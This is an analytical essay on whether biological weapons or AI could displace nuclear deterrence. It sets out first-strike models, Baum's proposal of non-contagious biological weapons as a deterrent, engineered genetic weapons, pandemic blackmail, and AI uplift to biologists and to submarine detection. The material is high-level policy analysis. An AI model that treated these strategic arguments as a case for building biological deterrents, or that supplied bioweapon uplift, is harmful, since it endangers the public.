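# Are biological weapons or AI displacing nuclear deterrence?

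## What nuclear deterrence requires and what could displace it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States used the first such weapons in 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and since the 1950s the threat of nuclear retaliation has been the main restraint on war between great powers. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025) explains that leaders who fear nuclear war become cautious about any step that might lead to it, so nuclear-armed states also have less incentive to fight each other with conventional forces.

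Some strategists now doubt that nuclear deterrence will last. Engineered biology might let a state threaten comparable harm for much less money. Artificial intelligence might create a new kind of threat, or help one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces before they could fire. Critics answer that neither technology can do what nuclear weapons do, and that both make nuclear war more likely. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact understanding of what nuclear weapons do, and most of that understanding dates from the 1950s and 1960s.

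### From punishment to mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that taking it would leave them worse off. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed, which is deterrence by denial, or threaten to inflict harm in return, which is deterrence by punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, traces the two terms to the political scientist Glenn Snyder in 1961. A fortified border is an example of denial, while bombers that can reach the invader's capital are an example of punishment. Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers relied mostly on punishment, since neither could count on stopping a large missile attack.

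Deterrence by punishment is vulnerable because an attacker may destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. An attack with that aim is a first strike. A state that can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation has a second-strike capability. Counterforce means targeting an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities.

In the 1960s, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara made second-strike capability the foundation of American policy, calling it "assured destruction". He defined it in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after a surprise first strike. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

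The Soviet Union wanted the same assurance. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the fiscal 1968 budget, observed that each side seemed to regard the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat, and that Moscow was putting smaller missiles into hardened, dispersed silos to protect them. McNamara took the Soviet worry seriously enough to argue against a large American missile defence. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he reasoned that the Soviets would enlarge their offensive force until it cancelled out the defence. He had made a similar case at the Glassboro summit that June to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes as bemused.

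Donald Brennan, a Hudson Institute strategist who opposed the policy of "assured destruction," pointed out in 1969 that the destruction would be mutual. He added "mutual" to the name to form the mocking acronym MAD, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). Mutual assured destruction now usually means a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. This condition can exist without a treaty, and neither side has to like it.

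### Why survivable forces matter more than large ones

Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that having hydrogen bombs is not enough to deter an attack, because the bombs must also be able to survive it and reach their targets. Many commentators in the late 1950s thought that possession was enough. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put the chance of a given bomber surviving an attack by the huge Russian force at about one in a million, even if the ten bombers were at ten separate sites in very strong shelters.

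Buying more bombers is an expensive way to fix this vulnerability. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other aids, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. A missile that could destroy the squadron, if it had no other protection, cost perhaps sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

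Surviving is only one of the hurdles he listed. A retaliatory force must:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms that start a war;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate, which someone must still be alive and able to send;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. get past active defences such as interceptors;
6. destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

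A force has to clear all six hurdles. If a weapon had an 80 per cent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles, and the chances were independent, it would complete its mission about one time in three. Improving a force's chances at one hurdle can also reduce its chances at another. Wohlstetter noted that submarines carrying the Polaris missile were excellent at surviving but hard to reach with an order, because an enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the communication centres.

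McNamara's memorandum shows how much the need to survive an attack raised the cost of a deterrent. He compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload on Minuteman II, a land-based missile in a fixed silo, and on the submarine-launched Polaris A-3. Counted as inventory, the payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. Counting only payload that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack, it cost $62.0 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. Polaris could therefore provide the same capacity to retaliate for about half the cost.

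The size of the American force had a less rigorous basis. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser when the United States chose to have 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Bundy said that Congress would find the number acceptably large, but that McNamara could not show that strategy required it. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

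Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who worried much less about deterrence than Wohlstetter did, thought a few bombs were enough to deter an attack. But *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, reports that he thought even a small force had to be able to survive an attack. He and Wohlstetter disagreed about how hard that is and how much surviving force is enough.

### When a first strike is worthwhile

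A simple condition makes that disagreement easier to see. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws it from game theorists' models of nuclear brinkmanship, as a contrast to a race for advanced AI. A state is considering a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, V the prize if it does, D the cost of the retaliation that follows if it does not, and I the cost of striking, which the attacker pays either way. Doing nothing leaves things as they are and counts as zero. The attacker breaks even when

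πV − (1−π)D − I = 0,

so a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1−π)D)/π.

If D = 100, I = 0 and the chance of disarming the opponent (π) is 0.1, the prize must exceed 900, nine times the damage that retaliation would do. The threshold falls to 100 at π = 0.5 and to about 11 at π = 0.9.

The threshold is much more sensitive to π than to D. With I at zero, doubling the damage from retaliation doubles V*, whereas raising π from 0.1 to 0.9 divides it by 81. To restore the old threshold of 900 through damage alone, a defender at π = 0.9 would need to threaten damage of 8,100 instead of 100, which is an argument for submarines over extra warheads.

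Waltz's position fits the same condition. He held that a low probability of a highly destructive attack getting through is enough to deter, which assumes that D is enormous compared with any prize a state could win. At D = 10,000 and π = 0.9, the threshold is still above 1,100. Wohlstetter doubted that D was so large. He wrote that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and that he could imagine circumstances in which Soviet planners would be confident of keeping their losses well below that. His case looks weaker against the arsenals McNamara described nine years later, but would look stronger again if a new technology pushed π towards one.

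The zero in the condition is the value of waiting, which may be negative. Wohlstetter's essay argued that deterrence is a matter of comparative risks, and that a government may see waiting as dangerous too if it is losing a regional war or expects to be attacked. If waiting carries an expected loss W, the threshold falls to (I + (1−π)D − W)/π. With D = 100, I = 0 and π = 0.5, a W of 40 lowers the threshold from 100 to 20, and a W of 50 lowers it to zero, so that striking first makes sense even with no prize.

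Two countries with vulnerable forces can push each other into that position. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, an early study of how to protect American bombers, warned that an American force able to hurt the Russians only by striking first would make both sides "trigger happy", because waiting would risk letting the other side strike first. If each side could devastate the other whether it struck first or second, neither would have much reason to hurry.

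The condition simplifies by treating disarming as all or nothing. A real first strike might leave a handful of weapons, and deterrence would then depend on how much harm those could do. The π that matters is the attacker's own estimate, so a government that wrongly believes it can disarm its rival is no less dangerous than one that can. Some of Wohlstetter's contemporaries found uncertainty reassuring because they thought nobody would gamble on an untried attack. He replied that the attacker picks the moment and can study the defender's weaknesses beforehand, and so faces less uncertainty than the defender.

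### Six tests for a deterrent

Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist of the period, held that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to a Hudson Institute paper on his work. A slightly different set of six requirements is more useful for comparing nuclear weapons with possible substitutes: the damage must be assured; it must be predictable; the force must survive attack; its owner must be able to show it without weakening it; the threat must be believable; and the opponent must be able to identify the sender, who must be able to hold back.

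Nuclear weapons do well on assured damage, though this depends on how many are delivered as well as on how destructive each one is. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons of the accuracy then expected would kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. To do the same to a city with good blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than a thousand. No superpower sheltered its cities on that scale, and McNamara's 400 delivered weapons left a wide margin.

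The damage from nuclear weapons is predictable as well as large. Planners on both sides could estimate roughly what a given number of warheads would do to a given list of cities, and McNamara's memorandum included such a table, though its figures remain classified. Unlike a pathogen, blast does not spread from person to person or mutate, and the target cannot vaccinate against it. The wider effects are harder to forecast, especially nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that smoke from burned cities might cause, but they would add to the basic damage without making it less certain.

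Nuclear forces have met the survival requirement well since missile submarines went to sea, at the price shown in McNamara's table. Survival is also the requirement most vulnerable to technical change, because it depends on the enemy failing to find the weapons.

A state can reveal its nuclear force fairly freely. McNamara told a public audience in San Francisco that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 Polaris submarines carrying another 656 launchers. This helped the Soviets little, because a missile in a hardened silo still works after the enemy learns that it exists, and McNamara did not have to reveal where the submarines were. But if a weapon depends on surprise, a state that proves it has the weapon also tells its opponent what to defend against.

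Credibility is the weakest part of nuclear deterrence. An opponent must believe in both the capability and the will to use it, as Defense Priorities notes, and this is hardest when the threat is meant to protect allies. An opponent may doubt, for example, that Washington would accept a hundred million American deaths over Berlin or Taiwan. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) presents the critics' case that a threat of mutual destruction is hard to believe and so may not deter. Some critics wanted stronger defences, and others wanted forces that could win a nuclear war. Either remedy might make the threat more believable, but it would also make an American first strike look more promising to a nervous Soviet planner, who would then have a reason to attack first. Disbelief is a smaller problem when the threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own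 country, because the attacker would be risking its own cities on the assumption that the victim would hold back.

The last test is whether an attack can be traced to its owner and whether the owner can hold back. A missile attack is hard to disown because radars and satellites can track the missile back towards its launch point, and few states own such missiles. Holding back matters just as much, because a threat deters only if the opponent expects to be spared if it behaves, and a weapon that might go off anyway gives no such assurance. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Air Force Magazine's reprint of a passage from 1960, illustrates this with an imaginary device. Protected from attack, perhaps deep underground, it would destroy all human life when a computer connected to it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Its retaliation would be as certain as possible,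 but Kahn thought it totally unsatisfactory because a single failure would kill too many people too automatically, and he was surprised how unanimously people agreed. Actual nuclear forces keep people involved in the decision to retaliate, though imperfectly. Wohlstetter pointed out that bombers could take off under orders to return unless told to continue, whereas nobody could reliably recall a missile.

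### Three meanings of "displaced"

The claim that biological weapons or AI is displacing nuclear deterrence can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Replacement is the claim that states will rely on another kind of threat in place of nuclear weapons. Supporting it requires showing that the substitute passes the six tests, or enough of them that a government would stake its survival on it. Low cost is not enough to show this. A cheap way to cause harm may not be a cheap deterrent, because the deterrent also includes everything that keeps the threat alive after an attack, makes it believable and keeps it under control. Minuteman was much cheaper to own than Polaris, but in McNamara's table it cost about twice as much per pound of payload left for retaliation after a heavy attack.

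Erosion is the claim that nuclear weapons will remain but nuclear retaliation will cease to be assured. In the first-strike condition, this means a rising π. Erosion requires no substitute weapon, only better means of finding submarines and mobile missiles, of cutting nuclear command and control (the people, sensors and communications through which leaders decide on and order nuclear use), or of intercepting whatever weapons survive a first strike. The worry is not new. The political scientist Brendan Green, whose work H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* discusses, argues that nuclear stalemate was always more fragile than the theory of MAD allows, and that this is why the superpowers continued their arms race in the 1970s, when each could supposedly already destroy the other. If Green is right, erosion is a matter of degree, and any new technology should be judged by how far it moves π and how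 quickly the other side can reverse the change.

A third claim is that nuclear risk now deserves less attention than other risks, such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. This doesn't follow from replacement or erosion, though people sometimes infer it from them. Replacement would reduce nuclear danger only if states gave up their arsenals, and a state could easily add a new threat while keeping the old one. Erosion makes nuclear retaliation less reliable, which is a reason to worry more about nuclear war, because the prize needed to justify a first strike falls as π rises. The claim about priorities could be true even with deterrence fully intact, if the other dangers had grown larger or if money spent on reducing them did more good.

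## The case for biological weapons as a cheaper deterrent

Officials and strategists have made the replacement claim about biological weapons for much longer than about AI, usually starting from cost. In the 1920s Shiro Ishii, an army doctor who later built up Japan's biological weapons programme, argued that such weapons would suit a country short of iron and other raw materials, and would probably be far cheaper than conventional weapons of similar lethality. According to Pilch and Pomper (2020), in *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*, Ishii also argued that Japan would benefit from having the weapons precisely because other countries opposed them. The programme killed a great many Chinese civilians but never produced a reliable weapon, and an attack in 1941 apparently infected Japan's own troops, causing nearly 10,000 cases of cholera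 and 1,700 deaths.

### The poor man's atomic bomb

In October 1988 Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of Iran's parliament and head of its military, told army commanders that chemical and biological weapons were "the poor man's atomic bombs" and easy to produce. Iran should at least consider them for its defence, he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Iraq had used poison gas in its eight-year war with Iran, which had just ended. A year earlier, in a speech that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, Rafsanjani had called for "a deterrent weapon" to counter the arsenals of Iran's enemies. So he had deterrence in mind, though he grouped together two kinds of weapon that differ considerably in cost and effect. The Federation also judges that by the end of the war Iran had probably begun planning to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that its leaders did not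 think chemical and biological weapons were good enough.

American writers adopted the phrase as a warning. The Washington Institute's *The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (1991) applied it to biological weapons in the Middle East after Saddam Hussein claimed to have missiles that could carry them. By the time Air & Space Forces Magazine published *The Poor Man's Nukes* in 1998, the Pentagon had ordered anthrax vaccinations for 1.4 million active troops.

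The slogan implies a large price difference. In 1969, a group of 14 experts from 14 countries, reporting to the United Nations Secretary-General, tried to estimate it. *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a New Zealand Press Association news report from that July, gives one of their estimates, which compared a one-megaton nuclear weapon with a load of nerve agent and a load of biological agent. The nuclear weapon required an investment of $5 billion to $10 billion over several years, and each of the others required $1 billion to $5 billion. On these figures, the nuclear option cost between the same as the biological one and ten times as much, and the midpoints of the ranges differ by a factor of two and a half.

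The United Nations experts rejected the inference that Rafsanjani later drew. Their report concluded that chemical and biological weapons were not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon. No army could rely on them alone, so a state would have to pay for them on top of its conventional forces. The agents were also a small part of the expense, since a squadron of modern bombers cost far more than the bombs it carried. Deploying such weapons on a large scale could be economically disastrous for many countries. McNamara's comparison of Minuteman and Polaris supported the same conclusion. Yet the report also accepted that any country, including a developing one, could somehow acquire a limited capability.

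Its estimate of the cost of defence supports the case more strongly than the price of the weapons. Civil defence against chemical and biological attack in a developed country of 100 to 200 million people would cost more than $15 billion to $25 billion, including shelters, warning systems, communications and medical aid. That sum would shelter only part of the population, with no assurance of complete protection. The attacker would spend $1 billion to $5 billion, so the defender would spend somewhere between three and 25 times as much. These estimates reflect 1969 prices and medicine. Such a difference in cost makes the threat attractive to a state that cannot win an ordinary arms race.

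### Why an unreliable weapon might still deter

A poor state's alternative to a biological weapon is a first handful of nuclear weapons, not anything like the American force of 1967. An enemy could probably find and destroy that handful. Nuclear weapons plants are conspicuous. Military work on pathogens looks much like public health research, as the political scientist Biberman (2021) notes in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*. Outsiders can misidentify such sites even when they are prepared to bomb them. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on suspicion that it made chemical weapons, and confusion about its real purpose followed.

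The first-strike condition gives a rough idea of what concealment could be worth. Add a term r for the chance that retaliation works once a leader orders it. The prize that would justify a first strike becomes

V* = (I + (1−π)rD)/π.

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is zero. A small, visible nuclear force might be almost certain to work if it survived (r = 1), but if the attacker had a 0.9 chance of destroying it first, V* would be about 111. If the attacker had only a 0.3 chance of destroying a hidden biological stock, and the stock would work three times in ten if it survived (r = 0.3), V* would be 700. The stock would match the nuclear force even if it worked only one time in twenty.

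These numbers are invented, and they favor biological weapons because they are based on the assumptions that a successful release would do as much harm as the nuclear weapons and that the attacker believes the stock exists. But they do show that unreliability alone does not prevent a weapon from deterring. If Waltz was right that a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter, the same reasoning seems to apply to biological weapons.

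However, states have not treated biological and nuclear weapons as interchangeable. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, a study of which states sought and acquired which weapons, finds that states seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons generally pursue them as complements. Once a state has nuclear weapons, it becomes less interested in the other kinds and sometimes gives them up. The United States fits this pattern, since President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, believing them unreliable as strategic deterrents. The Soviet Union is a clear exception, because it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in secret after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

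On this evidence, a biological weapon might tempt a state that has no nuclear weapons, perhaps as a stopgap. Persuading a nuclear-armed state to replace its nuclear weapons with biological ones would be much harder, yet that is the aim of the best-known proposal of recent years.

### Baum's winter-safe deterrence

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, wrote *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (2015) out of concern about nuclear winter, not cost. Climate research had persuaded him that a war fought with as few as 100 nuclear weapons could be catastrophic worldwide, and the world then had about 16,000. He also thought deterrence would probably fail eventually. False alarms had continued after the Cold War, as in 1995, when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. He therefore considered large arsenals intolerable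 even if they kept the peace in most years.

Many people who accept those premises call for disarmament. Baum was sympathetic but expected the call to fail, because the published defence policies of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all gave deterrence a central place. He saw four options. States could abandon deterrence, which they did not want to do. They could stockpile food and prepare to live through a nuclear winter, which he called dreary but perhaps feasible. They could carry on and hope to avoid one. Or they could find other weapons that deter as nuclear arsenals do without risking nuclear winter, an approach he called winter-safe deterrence.

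A few nuclear weapons would not cause a nuclear winter, so the proposal has to specify a limit. Baum started from the most heavily studied scenario, in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons on the other's cities. By one estimate, at least two billion people would then be at risk of starvation, not counting deaths from epidemics or further wars. Baum wrote that "nobody knows" whether civilisation would recover. He argued on ethical grounds that even a small probability of permanent collapse is a large risk, because it would deprive all future generations of their lives or prospects. Policy should therefore err towards smaller arsenals until research shows that larger ones are safe. He settled on a limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world, half the number in the scenario.

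The limit of 50 weapons is a cautious judgement. No model shows that 50 weapons are safe and 70 are not, and Baum said the figure could rise as uncertainty shrinks. He also conceded that a 50-weapon war might set off a new arms race and a larger war later. The limit has some extra margin because it is a world total, and most nuclear wars would not involve every nuclear-armed state.

The limit would leave each nuclear power with between five and ten weapons, and all except North Korea would have to make radical cuts. Estimates of the smallest force that can deter an attack range from ten survivable weapons to 1,700, with most between 100 and 500. Even with ten weapons each, nine states would have 90 in total, which is more than the limit allows. Something else would have to provide the lost deterrence, so Baum considered the alternatives.

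He asked that a deterrent threaten something the opponent values and survive a first strike. Its owner should be able to announce it, and the opponent should still have no good defence against it. He added a condition of his own, that the harm stay mostly local. These requirements overlap heavily with the six tests for a deterrent, though he treated attribution as a drawback of particular weapons rather than a general requirement.

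| Option | What it would threaten | Baum's main reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear arsenals within the limit | Cities | Tempting targets for a first strike |
| Conventional forces | Most targets, but gradually | May permit more frequent, smaller wars |
| Conventional prompt global strike (non-nuclear missiles that reach anywhere within an hour) | Selected military sites and leaders | Opponents may mistake it for a nuclear attack; useful for a first strike |
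| Neutron bombs (nuclear weapons that release more radiation and less blast) exploded at altitude | People | Shelters protect against them; states might explode them lower and burn cities |
| Chemical weapons | People | Treaty ban; civil defence; less potent by weight than biological toxins |
| Non-contagious biological weapons | People | Treaty ban; civil defence; anonymous attacks; proliferation |
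| Contagious biological weapons | People everywhere | Could cause a global catastrophe, so ruled out |
| Cyber weapons | Infrastructure | Depend on secrecy; hard to attribute |
| Nuclear weapons exploded very high up, for their electromagnetic pulse | Electrical equipment | Consequences little studied; might disable command systems |

Baum judged the last option best for threatening infrastructure. Such an explosion burns no cities, and a handful of large weapons might cover a whole country, so the arsenal would fit within the limit. For threatening populations, Baum found neutron bombs detonated at altitude and non-contagious biological weapons such as anthrax most promising.

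He wrote that biological weapons may be the only existing technology, apart from nuclear weapons, that could deter by threatening widespread civilian deaths. They are more potent by weight than chemical weapons, which makes them better suited to the missiles of a second-strike force. They also frighten people out of proportion to the physical harm they do, which is horrible but useful in a deterrent. If the agent does not spread from person to person, the harm stays roughly where the attacker inflicts it, with no equivalent of a nuclear winter.

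Contagious agents fail on that last point because a disease such as smallpox could spread worldwide and cause a catastrophe as severe as the one Baum wanted to prevent. Mass vaccination might contain the outbreak, but the weapon would then be a weaker deterrent because the target population could protect itself.

Baum listed serious problems with his own candidate. A population expecting retaliation can prepare for it, which favours a surprise first strike. Symptoms take time to appear, so an attacker might stay anonymous. Making the weapons respectable could encourage other states and terrorists to seek them, and might revive work on contagious agents too. Governments might also use them more often than nuclear weapons because they are less destructive. Baum thought more frequent small wars would be better for humanity than a small chance of one it never recovers from, though he admitted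 that this is little comfort to the people who would die in them. He allowed that, given these dangers, the world might be better off living with the risk of nuclear winter. He concluded only tentatively that winter-safe deterrence looked feasible, and his technical analysis mostly set politics aside. One critical reply, reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, accused him of building on a "long-standing myth".

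### Engineered weapons and the argument from precision

Baum compared agents that already existed. In a 2021 article, Biberman argues that new technology is removing the old objection that biological weapons are unpredictable and as likely to harm their users as their targets. She says gene editing, synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms with new functions) and AI would make engineered agents more dependable and let an attacker choose whom they affect. She calls these agents genetic weapons and expects them to combine the destructive potential of nuclear weapons with the accessibility of cyber weapons.

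If she is right, the threat could satisfy tests that older biological weapons fail, because the harm would be more predictable and less of it would spread back to the attacker. She adds that genetic weapons might reach the leaders who decide on war as well as civilians, so threatening to use them might influence those decisions more directly than threatening cities.

Biberman then asks which states would reveal that they had genetic weapons. Revealing a secret weapon deters opponents but gives up surprise. Drawing on the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, she argues that states are more willing to reveal a weapon when it is not unique and when the opponent is unlikely to find countermeasures. The choice also depends on how badly the state needs a deterrent. A nuclear-armed state already has one and would do better to keep its genetic weapons hidden, while a state without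 nuclear weapons would have more reason to announce them.

The announcement might not require a test. People remember COVID-19, which in her view may have served as a demonstration, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Since the technology is widely available, a government might only need to declare that it is willing to use it and give some sign that it is serious. But if nearly any government could make this threat, a government that is bluffing could make it too, and the target would learn little from hearing it.

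Precise targeting is also a poor fit for deterrence by punishment. Biberman observes that human populations have far more genetic similarities than differences, and that targeting becomes less precise as the target group grows. A threat to deter a great power must cover a very large and usually very mixed population, where selectivity would be weakest. Selective weapons, if anyone could make them, look better suited to assassination or persecution than to threatening a country of several hundred million people.

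She bases her forecast on expert interviews and on extrapolating from current research, and she cites people who doubt it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues that living materials will keep behaving unpredictably however good the tools become. In a 2018 assessment, the US National Academies listed several bottlenecks but expected some of them to ease.

Governments have at least shown interest. In 2012 Vladimir Putin predicted future weapons based on genetics, among other sciences, that would be comparable to nuclear weapons in effect but politically more acceptable. Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, collect similar passages from Chinese military writing, including a 2020 textbook that mentions "specific ethnic genetic attacks". The textbook lists these alongside epidemics and bioterrorism, so the passage may partly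 be a list of dangers to China. The US government has stopped short of claiming that China has an offensive programme today. Mauroni and Cross regard biological weapons as a supplement to conventional and nuclear forces. They imagine China using them in a limited way to help an invasion of Taiwan, while still relying on its nuclear arsenal to deter retaliation.

In her later article, *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, Biberman shifts her emphasis, arguing that genetic weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because they could take countless forms and a victim might be unable to detect or trace an attack. The two articles are compatible, since a state could make threats openly and still attack anonymously. But the later one describes a weapon that gets around nuclear deterrence, because a government cannot retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. Such a weapon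 would limit what nuclear weapons can prevent without replacing them with another deterrent.

### How far AI lowers the barrier

For decades, the standard reassurance about biological weapons was that making them takes practical skill that nobody can learn from a textbook. History supports this view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, staff and strong motivation, but all its attempted biological attacks in the 1990s failed.

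AI has weakened that reassurance, though unevenly. In a January 2026 interview (Wiblin 2026), Richard Moulange, an AI and biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said that most studies had found little evidence that AI helped beginners, but that it helped biologists with doctorates more, and increasingly so. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these biologists little advantage, Claude 4 Opus gave them a meaningful one, and Claude 4.5 Opus brought them close to a threshold that the company had set in advance as critical. On another test, of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, virologists scored 22 per cent on questions within their own specialities. The best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent, and much stronger models have appeared since. The test cannot measure manual skill, but it covers much of the troubleshooting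 knowledge that people had thought out of reach.

Wiblin pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. AI helps most in the middle of the curve, because people at the bottom fail even with good advice and people at the top hardly need it. The expertise needed to reach the middle depends on the task, and for the most difficult projects, only a state programme may be close enough to success for the help to matter.

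A country with a few good university departments and no weapons programme is probably somewhere in that middle. The cost of building a poor man's bomb is falling for such a country, for its neighbours and for capable private groups. The State Department assesses that Russia, Iran and North Korea are all pursuing biological weapons, and none of them advertises it. Biberman would expect secrecy from Russia and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons. If the American assessment is correct, Iran's silence fits her account less well, because a state without nuclear weapons should have the most to gain from announcing a biological weapons programme.

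### Threatening a pandemic

In the most extreme version of the argument, a weak state facing conquest would threaten to release a contagious disease, knowing that its own people would suffer along with everyone else's. This threat would resemble Kahn's doomsday machine.

If an invader expects to gain G from conquest and lose H in a pandemic, invading is not worth it when the chance that the weak state releases a pathogen exceeds G/H. With G at 20 and H at 1,000, a chance of just over 2 per cent is enough. The weak state therefore only has to convince the invader that a desperate regime might carry out the threat. It does not need selective weapons or a large force. Leaders who expect to lose power and perhaps their lives may also care less about what happens to their country afterwards.

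Neither Baum nor Biberman argues that a state should want such a weapon. Baum rules out contagious agents altogether. Biberman comes closer, citing a medical expert who thought threatening to set off an outbreak could serve as blackmail, and suggesting that apocalyptic regimes or groups might use genetic weapons openly. Somebody who wants the world to end is not practising deterrence, because no concession would make them hold back. Blackmail is closer to deterrence, and a regime that wants to survive could attempt it.

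Such a regime would also be threatening itself. The United Nations experts warned in 1969 that large-scale use would endanger the country that started it as much as the country under attack, whatever protection it had prepared. An invader might therefore expect the regime to back down at the last moment. The regime could respond by making release harder to stop, through standing orders or by handing control to junior officers, but each step would raise the chance of a release when nobody had invaded. If that chance were half a per cent a year, it would come to nearly 10 per cent over twenty years, and a release would endanger many countries that had never threatened the regime.

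## The case that AI will make nuclear forces vulnerable

Biological weapons could displace nuclear deterrence only by giving states another threat to rely on. The main worry about AI is that it would erode nuclear deterrence by helping an attacker destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, cut them off from their commanders or shoot them down in flight. Any of these would raise π, the chance that a first strike disarms the opponent.

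### Counterforce before AI

The argument took its modern form before most strategists paid much attention to AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making a disarming strike possible again. States protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them, and building enough that some will survive. Lieber and Press thought all three methods were becoming less effective.

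According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their own summary of the article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At the 1985 rate, an attacker would need 25 warheads for a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo, or 5,000 to have that chance against each of 200 silos. At the 2017 rate, two warheads per silo would leave an average of two of the 200 standing, and three per silo would give a better than 80 per cent chance of destroying them all. These calculations assume that warheads fail independently, so they would not hold if one fault affected all of them.

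Hiding was always the stronger protection for nuclear forces, and the evidence that it is weakening is less exact. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press noted that the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. They also noted that submarines have been vulnerable before, since the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea for periods of the Cold War.

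Lieber and Press argued that arms control treaties that cut only nuclear weapons reduce the number of targets a first strike must hit, while the conventional weapons, sensors and missile defences that threaten those targets keep improving. They therefore advised the United States to avoid further cuts and to strengthen its own counterforce. They thought powerful states could still protect their forces and maintain deterrence, while weaker states with small arsenals would struggle to do so. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) challenged even this view in *New Era or New Error?*, published in the same journal.

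AI is now central to the argument, whereas in 2017 it was one of several technologies listed as helpful. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on a 2026 podcast that a state could undermine a rival's second-strike capability in three ways: by destroying the whole arsenal, by disabling nuclear command and control, or by intercepting the missiles launched in retaliation.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

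Submarines and mobile launchers survive because searchers have too much ocean and land to watch and too much data to sift. Sensors pick up faint traces of them, and machine learning is good at separating such traces from noise and at combining weak evidence from different kinds of sensors (sensor fusion).

An invented example shows why combining sensor readings helps so much. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a submarine is in a given patch of ocean, and that a certain magnetic reading is 20 times as likely if the submarine is there as if it is not. That reading alone raises the chance to about one in 500, which is too low for targeting. If three other instruments provide equally strong evidence, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. The gain is much smaller when errors occur together, as they often do in practice, since one storm can disturb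 several sensors at once.

AI might improve the sensors as well as the analysis. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of superconductors, which are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Materials that superconduct at higher temperatures would be easier to deploy at sea. AI has begun to help chemists look for them, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared. The writer Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects AI-assisted research to make missile guidance more accurate too.

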